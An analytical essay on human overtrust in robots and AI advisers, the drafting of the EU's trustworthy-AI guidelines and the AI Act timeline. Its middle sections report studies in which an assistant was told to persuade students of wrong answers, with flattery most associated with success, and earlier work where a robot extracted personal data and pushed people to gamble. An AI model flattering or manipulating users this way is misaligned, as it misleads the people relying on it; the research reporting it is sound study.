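Guests who had met the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. In all, 27 of the 40 guests poured the juice into the plant.

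How well a robot drives is little evidence of whether its owner wants juice in the plant pot, and guests had good reason to refuse even the robot that worked perfectly. The number of people who complied in both groups is therefore more worrying than the lack of a difference between the groups. That lack of a difference is also uncertain because, if the groups were equal in size, an experiment with 40 people would reliably detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points or more in how many poured the juice.

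In a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the same team examined the guests' explanations for their behaviour. Twenty-six (65%) said they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or would not normally behave like this, and the true number may be higher because the researchers did not ask about it directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and if they poured the juice because a scientist seemed to want it, they were trusting the university rather than the robot.

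Another of the team's results doesn't quite fit "autopilot", though. People's willingness to comply depended significantly on the kind of request, such as whether they could undo its effects. So at least some of them were thinking about the consequences, but they didn't give much weight to the robot's record.

One reviewer objected that trust requires something to be at stake. Salem and colleagues agreed, but replied that an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger in it. They would prefer long studies in people's own homes. As an example of what could go wrong there, they describe a malfunctioning robot that repeats the same medication reminder until a person with dementia takes an overdose.

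### A robot guide in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency that looked real for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and an endowed chair at the Georgia Institute of Technology supported the work. According to the university's announcement, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers, most of them college students, were not told what the research was about. Each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red. The robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway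 they had come in by.

The main comparison involved 26 people. According to slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 13 had followed a robot that took an efficient route to the room, and 13 had followed one that took a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling twice. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. All 26 followed it in the emergency. The team then tried variations on the other volunteers. In one, with six people, the robot gave plainly wrong directions. People began to question its directions when it made obvious errors during the emergency, but some still followed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

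Thirteen out of thirteen is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if one person in ten would have ignored a robot with that record, a group of 13 would still all follow it about a quarter of the time. A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), does support the general finding. Researchers set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

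Following the robot may also have been reasonable. The hallway the volunteers had come through was full of smoke, which was itself a reason to leave by the back exit. Since every volunteer met a robot, nobody knows how many would have gone that way without one. Evacuees also tend to leave through the door they entered. Wagner links crowding at these doors to heavy casualties like those in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, so a robot that could draw people to another exit might save lives. The dark room test is much better evidence of overtrust, but it involved only six people. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, although few of them noticed the exit sign.

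When the team ran a similar evacuation on a computer screen, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that people trusted the robot in the building because of time pressure and its apparent authority. If they are right, a questionnaire or simulation could make people seem better at judging when to trust a robot than they would be in a fire.

An experiment by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner also describes, addresses the objection that people obey robots in experiments because they have volunteered to take part. The subjects were students who had recently received a security warning and did not know they were in an experiment. When a robot had an excuse for coming through a secure door, 80% opened it. Of the 15 people who said afterwards that they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, 13 had let it in.

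Both publicly funded teams started out wanting people to trust robots. The Hertfordshire researchers wrote of increasing the "acceptance and persuasiveness" of robots in homes and healthcare. Wagner, of the Georgia team, said that the team had wanted to know whether people would be willing to trust rescue robots, and that a more important question now might be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much". Both teams nonetheless found, and published, that people could trust robots too much. Both measured what people did and deliberately made the robot perform worse for some participants.

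### What the word "trustworthy" does

Manufacturers and legislators often describe AI as "trustworthy". *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) tested whether the word affects users. The researchers, at LMU Munich, gave 478 online participants a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and said it came from experts. Everyone then read the same three short stories about AI that helps a driver plan, park or steer, with only the label changed. Participants said how far they would blame the AI or hold it accountable, and how confident they would feel using it or learning to drive with it. They then answered eight questions adapted from the Technology Acceptance Model.

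The label made no significant difference to blame, accountability or confidence. It didn't change the total acceptance score, the intention to use the technology or even general trust in it. It raised only the ratings of how easy the AI would be to use and how benevolent it was. The researchers had expected the label to lower the benevolence rating.

Two positive results out of 13 comparisons is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce 0.65 on average at the usual 5% threshold. Each question about acceptance also had just one item, and the two groups read different definitions, so the label itself may not be responsible. If the effect is real, it is still an odd one to fund, because a driver who thinks a parking system is benevolent doesn't know any more about whether it will hit something. For anyone hoping to increase uptake by calling systems trustworthy, the more useful finding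 is that the label made little difference.

### Calibration with AI advisers

Dorsch and Deroy's participants never used a system, so nobody could compare their answers with its performance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made that comparison possible by fixing how often an assistant was right. In the first three of their four experiments, psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. Most conversed with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a model since withdrawn. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time with one group and never with another. The first two experiments also had a third group, which got correct advice half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always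 disagreed with the student.

Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who took the assistant's advice replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The table shows the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation.

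| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on the assistant that had misled them, although reliance was still high, at 61%, for an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Students in the second experiment did notice some difference between the assistants, rating the always-correct one as wrong less often (3.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for the one that was never correct). As in Hertfordshire, the change in ratings did not carry over to behaviour. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to start low and grow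 as the assistant gave correct advice, but it started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes.

The researchers had instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, which is a harsher condition than an ordinary fault, and students lost nothing by getting a physics answer wrong. The results also make the Georgia fire harder to explain. Students who could see an assistant's errors used that knowledge, but volunteers who had watched a robot get lost still followed it when they again had to find their way. Urgency or the smoke in the hallway may explain this.

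Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in Britain 15 predictions by an AI system that classifies skin lesions. To measure calibration, they compared each person's ratings with the system's accuracy on the cases that person saw. Participants did not learn the true diagnoses, and the researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

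Ventura and colleagues also varied what people heard beforehand. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions made almost no difference. One group learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. This affected how well their case-by-case trust matched performance, compared with the group that received the least information, but only on three of six performance measures. It had no lasting effect on their general trust in the system. People's ratings of "trust" and "trustworthiness" were highly correlated (0.93), so a survey that asks about both may be measuring the same thing twice.

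Overtrust is not universal. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their chances to correct an answer with the AI's help, and AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates are low, but they have different bases, so they don't show which mistake was more common. When one of the systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, however, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time.

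### The case against "no trust, no use"

If people often rely on machines too readily, research that aims only to increase trust could do harm. Carli and Najjar raise a further objection, which would apply even if the robot worked well. They argue that trust is a state of mind that depends on a person's emotions, past experience and early attachments, so a researcher who only wants to raise trust has to change something in the person rather than the machine. They consider this a form of manipulation because it interferes with how people perceive the robot and make decisions. Their own paper received public funding from Luxembourg's national research fund and the European funding network CHIST-ERA.

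They give two examples from robot design. Some robots hesitate before acting, because hesitation seems human. Others have "inner speech", meaning they talk to themselves aloud while they work, and people find them more competent and trustworthy.

Taken literally, the argument proves too much. A warning label also changes a state of mind, and so does a truthful report that the robot gets three reminders in ten wrong. Those are not manipulation, since the person ends up with an attitude that depends on the facts about the machine. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, provide a formula that helps to make this distinction. They model how a person interprets an AI system's stated confidence as

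log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the confidence the system displays and v is the person's own estimate of the chance that it is right. The number b is baseline trust, and w is how much weight the person gives to the displayed confidence. Raising b makes someone trust the system more whether or not it is right. A well-chosen w makes trust rise and fall with a signal that may contain real information.

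In one experiment, each of 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI system was right. They saw only its confidence score and got feedback immediately after each judgement. At first they trusted the system too much, treating a score of 50% as if it meant about 65%. When the system was overconfident, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Some participants had a system that was more often right when it reported low confidence, and 44% of them never properly worked this out. People can evidently correct for overconfidence if they get feedback and higher scores still mean the system is more likely to be right.

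The same test works for hesitation. If a care robot pauses because its camera image and its medication list don't match, the resident has a reason to check the tablet. If its designers programmed it to pause now and then because users like it, the pause gives the resident no information and might even make a wrong reminder more convincing. Similarly, a nurse has a chance to catch a mistake if the robot's inner speech states its actual plan ("two white tablets from the blue box"), but not if the speech is scripted.

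Humanlike conversation raised reliance without raising accuracy. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant's last answer was always wrong. When it appeared as a bare hint, 17% of students adopted it, and when the assistant argued for it in conversation, 42% did. Of the assistant's tactics, flattery was most closely associated with students adopting the wrong answer.

Apologies can have a similar effect. Wagner reports that in the on-screen evacuations, a robot that had taken people the long way round could win back some of their trust with an apology or with "I promise to be a better guide next time", if the message came at the right moment. These messages did not improve the robot's guidance. In another message, the robot said it had had trouble seeing but had fixed its camera, which would be useful information if true. Explanations of an AI system's output, which the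 American defence research agency DARPA has paid researchers to test, raise the same question of whether they reveal errors or just sound convincing.

But Carli and Najjar may overestimate how easily designers can produce trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that making AI more humanlike led users to see it as more human, but the effect on trust varied from place to place. The researchers concluded that humanlike design did not override people's judgement of whether the AI could help them or shared their goals.

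### If people will trust machines anyway

Carli and Najjar reply to philosophers who hold that nobody should trust a machine that people will do so anyway, since they naturally attribute human qualities to things they deal with repeatedly. This is also the best defence of the research that Carli and Najjar criticise. If trust arises whether or not anyone encourages it, researchers have to find out how, and that sometimes means building a robot that people trust for bad reasons and watching what happens. But anyone can use the results. A company could use the finding about apologies to keep customers loyal to a poor product, and a regulator could use it to restrict apologies by machines that have not been repaired.

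A group of researchers tried to organise this work after an online workshop in September 2020 with about 25 participants, from fields including law, philosophy, anthropology and robotics. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues (2021), in *Overtrusting robots*, set out six topics:

- a definition of overtrust that different disciplines can share
- deception by robots and other autonomous systems
- the tendency to treat machines as human, especially among children, older people and marginalised groups
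- who is responsible for what in the settings where overtrust occurs
- how liability law should divide the risk
- education that helps people recognise when they trust a machine too much

Deception was a practical concern. In earlier work by Aroyo and others, a robot obtained sensitive personal information from people and persuaded them to gamble. Researchers in the field also routinely deceive participants, often by having a hidden person operate the robot, as in the Georgia experiment.

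The agenda covers law and responsibility well, but none of its six topics is specifically about measuring how well reliance matches performance. The later experiments also give little support for education, if that means telling people things in advance. Most of what Ventura and colleagues told their participants beforehand had little effect, while quick feedback made a large difference to the students who talked to GPT-4.5. A care home might benefit more from a weekly list of the robot's mistakes than from a course on overtrust.

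Researchers at TU Wien, a public university in Vienna, approached the subject more broadly. *Trust in robots*, a book edited by Koeszegi and Vincze, brings together work on making robots trustworthy and on how people come to trust them. In a chapter titled *Building trust in robots*, de Pagter (2022) groups existing ideas about trust-building by how researchers view robots. Some treat a robot as a partner with whom a person interacts, as the Hertfordshire team did. Others treat it as an engineered product within a larger social system, so they build trust by changing how people design it. A third group regards robots as a technology that may disrupt laws and norms, which would make building trust partly a job for legislators.

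De Pagter adds a fourth approach, based on the stories people tell about robots and the futures they imagine for them. This approach fits the fire experiment rather well. The volunteers had little experience of the robot, and for half of them that experience was bad, but it was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after seeing it fail.

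In a later dissertation, *Trust in speculations*, de Pagter (2025) argues that exploring what robots could become, as part of an ethics that tries to anticipate problems, can foster trust in them. That may be a sensible way to discuss technology that does not exist yet. But when a robot is already present, people's ideas of what robots can do may stop them from noticing what this one does.

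## How the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI were written

In April 2018 the European Commission published a strategy for AI. It aimed to boost uptake by raising public and private investment, to prepare for economic and social change, and to provide an ethical and legal framework. That June the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG). The group was to write ethics guidelines for the people who develop and use AI, and then to advise the EU and its member states on policy and investment, including how to distribute research money.

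Nearly half the members came from companies, among them Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who belonged to the group, presented a breakdown at the European Parliament in March 2019: 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, counts 26 industry representatives because it includes the lobbying associations. According to the article, the software company SAP was represented by an employee, the trade association Digitaleurope and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated the group and that it was remarkable to have no academic expert on data protection.

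Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, defends this mixture in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Companies were included, Smuha explains, because they knew how AI is used and would be asked to apply the guidelines voluntarily. The group adopted its texts by consensus and would have voted only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Metzinger also signed the text, which he later attacked.

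The members had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it. Many thought this was too short. They had planned to test their checklist on a few real uses of AI before publishing it, but ran out of time.

### What the guidelines ask for

The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A robust system does not cause harm by accident, either through technical failure or because of the setting in which people use it.

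The guidelines then set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. The group derived seven requirements from these principles. The questions in the last column apply the requirements to the care-home robot and are not the group's wording.

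| Requirement | Topics it covers | A question about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Can a nurse overrule it? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability | How often does it name the wrong tablet? |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, data quality, access to data | Who can see the bedroom recordings? |
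| Transparency | Traceability, explanations, communication | Do residents know what it cannot do? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias, accessibility, involving those affected | Does it understand a resident with slurred speech? |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | Do residents see fewer people? |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Who pays if someone takes the wrong tablet? |

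An assessment list turns each requirement into questions for developers. The Commission had organisations try it out until December 2019, and the group published a final version in July 2020.

Unlike RoboCompass, this list covers how well the machine works. A robot that got three reminders in ten wrong would do badly on the second requirement. But accuracy is one of 23 topics, and the list sets no error rate that counts as a failure, so the maker has to decide whether 30% is too high.

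Unlike the April version, the December draft had ten requirements and a fifth principle, beneficence ("do good"), over which members disagreed. The draft also treated legal and ethical compliance as one component of trustworthy AI. Commenters objected that this blurred the difference between what firms must do and what they might choose to do, and a few lawyers among the members went through the text to separate the two.

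The group also changed what it wrote about the purpose of trust. A key sentence in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) begins "Trust is a prerequisite" for people to develop, deploy and use AI. In April the first word became "Trustworthiness". Both versions are doubtful as descriptions of behaviour, since people in Hertfordshire did what a visibly faulty robot asked. But the second is a much better statement of what ought to happen, because it directs attention to the product.

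The draft was inconsistent about whether people should trust AI only as far as it deserves or whether more trust is always better. It told developers to inform people about a system's capabilities and limits so that they could form realistic expectations. But it also listed "trust optimization towards users" among the good ends that AI could serve, alongside cheap public services and the protection of democracy, and said that ethics and robustness would "generate user trust and, hence, facilitate AI's uptake".

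### The red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that should be ruled out in Europe without negotiation. According to Klöver and Fanta, the two men held several workshops and proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are.

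Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Metzinger told the journalists that many industry representatives had pressed for the deletion. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side, but they represented different interests and their accounts are compatible. Smuha's defence of the process does not contradict them. However, "industry" is a loose description, since one of the two people who drew up the red lines worked for a company.

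The group kept all four subjects in some form. The draft published in December covered them under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the group had chosen this milder heading before anyone outside saw a draft. In a note under the heading, the group acknowledged that its members disagreed about how concerning these uses were. The section's wording was also fairly soft. On scoring, it asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out, although an earlier page of the same draft said flatly, "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." On weapons, it supported the European Parliament's call for a binding international position, but added that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage.

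The final text in April also moved the concerns from the end of the first chapter, where the draft had placed them with the rights and principles that all AI should respect, to a closing section of examples after the assessment list. That section begins with the good AI can do. A developer could work through the requirements without consulting the concerns.

The final text does contain one instruction to stop. Developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between principles should not go ahead with the system in that form, and some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off at all. Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides for the Parliament, directly under the complaint that no non-negotiable red lines remained. A ban on scoring citizens would apply to a ministry whatever it thought of its own scheme, whereas under the trade-off rule the ministry judges the scheme itself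 and stops only if it finds no acceptable trade-off.

### The passage on long-term risks

The draft's section on concerns ended with a passage that its authors called "highly controversial". All current AI was domain-specific, they wrote, and anything further off was speculative. But some developments might do very great harm even if they were very improbable, and the draft gave three examples, each with a note explaining the danger:

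- Artificial consciousness could create large amounts of suffering in machines, and might oblige people to grant some of them rights.
- Artificial moral agents, which would form moral judgements and act on them without a human, could make it hard to keep people responsible for what happens.
- An artificial general intelligence that built ever more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had put those values in carefully.

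The authors concluded from this that Europe should keep such possibilities in view and invest resources in reducing uncertainty about them. The argument requires only that the chance of a disaster is not negligible and that research could tell us more about it.

The April text kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which recommends assessing them regularly, so Klöver and Fanta exaggerate when they report that the passage "disappeared completely". The examples went into a footnote, where the group wrote that some people regard them as long-term concerns and many others find them unrealistic. The group cut the three explanations of what could go wrong and the request to invest. Cutting the request was the most consequential change, because the group was about to advise on research spending. Towards the end of the work, Metzinger also prepared some text with Olle Häggström, a Swedish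 mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI, but Häggström reports that this effort was unsuccessful.

Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics. Smuha writes that members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of the last meeting. They widely accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but disagreed over whether these particular developments belonged among those risks. The opposition did not come mainly from companies, and members often did not split by sector into industry, academia and civil society. The public comments were just as divided.

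Metzinger himself told the journalists that the scenarios were very unlikely, so the quarrel was partly about whether the document should discuss unlikely things. The sceptics may have feared that this would make the document look foolish. Both sides accepted a premise that has since become false, because general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations without specialists setting up each task.

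Smuha argues that consensus protected the weaker members, because no group of stakeholders could impose its views on the rest. But a body that needs nearly everyone's agreement also tends to drop whatever a determined minority refuses to accept. Industry representatives could use this against the red lines, and two ethicists against the long-term risks. The need for agreement also helps explain why so much of the remaining text was general enough for anyone to accept.

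### Can a machine be trustworthy?

On the day of publication, Metzinger attacked the guidelines in a German newspaper. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces parts of the article, including his statement that trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that good, robust AI would only make an untrustworthy government more effective at behaving badly. He also thought that the story of trustworthy AI served to develop markets. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, points out that these are separate criticisms. Whether the concept makes sense doesn't depend on whether it is used for marketing.

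The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had argued in 2018 that nobody should trust AI, and Freiman distinguishes two arguments in Bryson's work. The first is that trust holds between peers, and people and machines are not peers. The second is that we can trace what an AI system does back to the humans responsible, however complex the system is. Companies and ministries are complex and autonomous too, and we hold them accountable by keeping records of who did what. When a car fails, we pursue the manufacturer. If we can do the same with software, we do not need to trust the software itself. Bryson worries that talk of trusting the machine will make it easier for the people behind it to avoid blame.

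Mark Ryan's 2020 article argues against the concept in more detail. *In AI We Trust* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises how Ryan sorts theories of trust into three kinds. In a rational account, I trust you if your past behaviour leads me to predict that you will do what I need, whatever your motives. In an affective account, I also expect you to act out of goodwill towards me. In a normative account, I expect you to act because you have a commitment to me. AI has neither goodwill nor commitments, so it can meet only the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance rather than trust. He therefore prefers the term "reliable AI".

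His example, borrowed from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears the law. The staff can rely on him, but they would be unwise to call him trustworthy. Conversely, two countries that have always fought each other may still sign a peace treaty. Their record gives them no reason to predict good behaviour, so if they trust each other at all, their trust must be based on something else.

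The employer is a good example, but it may show something other than what Ryan wants it to show. The employer's motive matters partly because the women can use it to predict what he would do if the law changed. We can also ask what a machine with no motives would do if its circumstances changed. A reminder robot may be right every day of its trial but go wrong when the pharmacy changes the packaging, or when an update gives the maker a reason to promote one brand of tablet. An engineer who looks for such failures is examining more than the robot's record, and doesn't have to assume that the robot cares about anybody.

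The group heard the objection during the consultation and added a paragraph in reply. In the passage Smuha quotes, the group says that striving for trustworthy AI concerns "the trustworthiness of all actors and processes" around a system throughout its life, as well as the system itself. This answers Metzinger's case of a bad government, because robust software in its hands would not count as trustworthy AI. The group also concedes a good deal to Bryson, because if trust belongs with the makers, owners and inspectors, it would be clearer to name them. Ryan considered this wider reading and was not persuaded, arguing that putting an AI system into a network of people does not make the system itself capable of being trusted.

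Another reply is that a machine can have obligations without having a mind. On this view, someone is trustworthy to the extent that they are strongly disposed to meet their obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its function. That function can come from what the designer intended, or from what things of that kind have done for people in the past, which is why people keep making them. If a designer writes a tumour detector so that it crashes whenever it meets a common sort of tumour, the machine works as designed but is untrustworthy, because it fails at what tumour detectors are for. This explains why the items on a list like the HLEG's belong there. Safety, for example, is on the list because a dangerous machine is failing at its job.

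A radically new system has no past, so its only function is the one its designer gave it. The theory is therefore least useful where buyers are most uncertain. A sharp knife would also count as trustworthy under this theory, though critics such as Ryan would call it merely reliable.

A third group of philosophers asks what purpose we want the word "trust" to serve. Imagine software that detects skin cancer very well in tests, but whose makers trained it mostly on pictures of light skin. It does worse on dark skin, nobody can explain how it reaches a diagnosis, and nobody has settled who is responsible for its mistakes. Calling it "reliable" describes the test results but leaves out many of these problems. These philosophers therefore propose a kind of trust specific to AI. Like trust in people, it matters when a person is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome, and it requires more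 than reliability. Trust in people also requires goodwill or commitment, while trust in AI requires fairness, transparency, oversight and so on.

This shows that a person can use the phrase coherently. It doesn't quite show that we need it, since "responsible AI" or "acceptable AI" would serve the same purpose with less risk of suggesting that the software has good intentions. Freiman expects the phrase to stay in use whatever philosophers think of it, and worries about people assigning responsibility to machines that cannot bear it.

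A robot can give people good reason to depend on it, or fail to, whether or not it has motives, so the phrase "trustworthy AI" is not nonsense. Bryson's practical point is much stronger. The phrase becomes harmful when it lets a care home say "the system was trustworthy" instead of naming the person who should have noticed the errors.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". In his slides he defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote that its few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

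The group's draft is the best evidence that the idea had a commercial purpose. The group hoped to use ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI" and to make Europe more competitive. The draft repeated the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", which commenters found too narrow because people in Europe need protection from AI made anywhere. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, whose work Freiman reviews, accept that AI could be trustworthy if one counts the people involved as part of it, but they are sceptical of attempts to sell trustworthiness as a ready-made label.

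Industry may not have invented the story of trustworthy AI. Freiman could not trace where the term came from, and credits the HLEG's draft with making it popular. The Commission, as funder, had already started the story by making the uptake of AI part of its strategy before the group existed, and it chose the group's members. Companies found the story convenient and probably strengthened it.

Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. The delay gained some months for Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. Floridi, who had helped to keep the long-term risks out, later described a tactic he called "ethics lobbying", in which firms regulate themselves while campaigning against new legal norms. But on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same 52 people published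 their policy and investment recommendations. They called for measures to make Europe more competitive and for a single European market for trustworthy AI, and urged the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" in the guidelines. They also asked it to consider compulsory traceability, audits and checks before use for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

Smuha uses this second document to defend the group. The Commission had told the members to write non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law, so in her view critics are wrong to blame the members for producing a voluntary text. She notes that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. Her defence is fair to the members, but it also means that part of the complaint applies to the Commission, which decided that the guidelines should come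 first and the advice on law second.

Metzinger's second charge is the stronger one, though it is too broad. The guidelines did serve to promote AI, and both he and Pachl describe industry representatives removing the firmest language. But the claim that ethics would replace regulation proved wrong in the EU, which later passed its AI Act. The charge also doesn't explain the cut to the material on long-term risks, since the members who reportedly threatened to leave in that case were academics.

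In the same newspaper article, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was not proud, "but which is nevertheless the best in the world on the subject". He was comparing the EU with the United States and China, which in his view had nothing of the kind. He thought the guidelines' foundation in European fundamental rights was excellent and their choice of abstract principles at least acceptable, but believed that the substance had been lost at the level of long-term risks and concrete applications.

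He wanted universities to take over the next stage of the debate from industry. In his slides, he proposed spending 12.5% of the investment in AI on a European centre for ethics and a network across all European universities for teaching and spreading its results. If he meant the €20 billion that Klöver and Fanta say the EU had announced, 12.5% would have been €2.5 billion, more than 800 times the budget of Robotics4EU.

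## Trust as a condition of uptake in EU policy and research calls

In February 2020, while the HLEG was still revising its assessment list, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out plans to build on the group's guidelines. It invited comments on future rules for AI and stated a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of certain uses, with trust meant to connect the two.

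### The argument of the White Paper

The Commission argued that rules would make AI trustworthy, and that people would therefore trust it and so use it. It wrote that a clear regulatory framework would build trust among consumers and businesses "and therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

On the first page, trustworthiness is the "prerequisite" for uptake, the word the HLEG had settled on after its draft. Eight pages later, officials listed a lack of trust, along with a lack of investment and skills, as a main reason why AI was not spreading faster. The difference between trustworthiness and trust matters for research because officials can try to remedy a lack of trust by persuading people as well as by improving the systems.

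The Commission gave no source for its claim about lack of trust. It did give figures for lack of investment, reporting that about €3.2 billion went into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia.

Rules could also increase uptake without changing how people feel about AI. A hospital may put off buying a robot until the law makes clear who pays if it injures a patient. Companies also dislike having to meet different rules in each country. Malta had already introduced a voluntary certificate for AI, Denmark was testing a data ethics seal, and a German commission had proposed regulating AI at five levels of risk. The European Commission mentioned legal certainty and a single market as well as trust, so a rise in uptake after the rules came in would not show that trust had caused it.

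The White Paper described real defects in existing products. It cited research on facial-analysis programs that rarely misidentified the gender of lighter-skinned men but often misidentified that of darker-skinned women. It also described children's smartwatches that do the child no direct harm but are so insecure that a stranger could use them to reach the child. Rules against such defects would make products more trustworthy, whether or not they increased sales. But the Commission also thought it "essential" that hospitals, transport services and public administrations "rapidly begin to deploy" AI. Officials who have already decided on rapid deployment will not welcome evidence that patients are right to be wary.

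### The AI Act at the end of 2026

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 1 of the Act put both of the White Paper's objectives into law. The Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

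The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some uses and puts obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The bans include social scoring and police use of real-time biometric identification in public places. Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted red lines on both subjects, among others, and these two returned at least partly as binding law.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bears the date 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Its effect on the timetable was as follows:

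| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, including social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 (added by the amendment) |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
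| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

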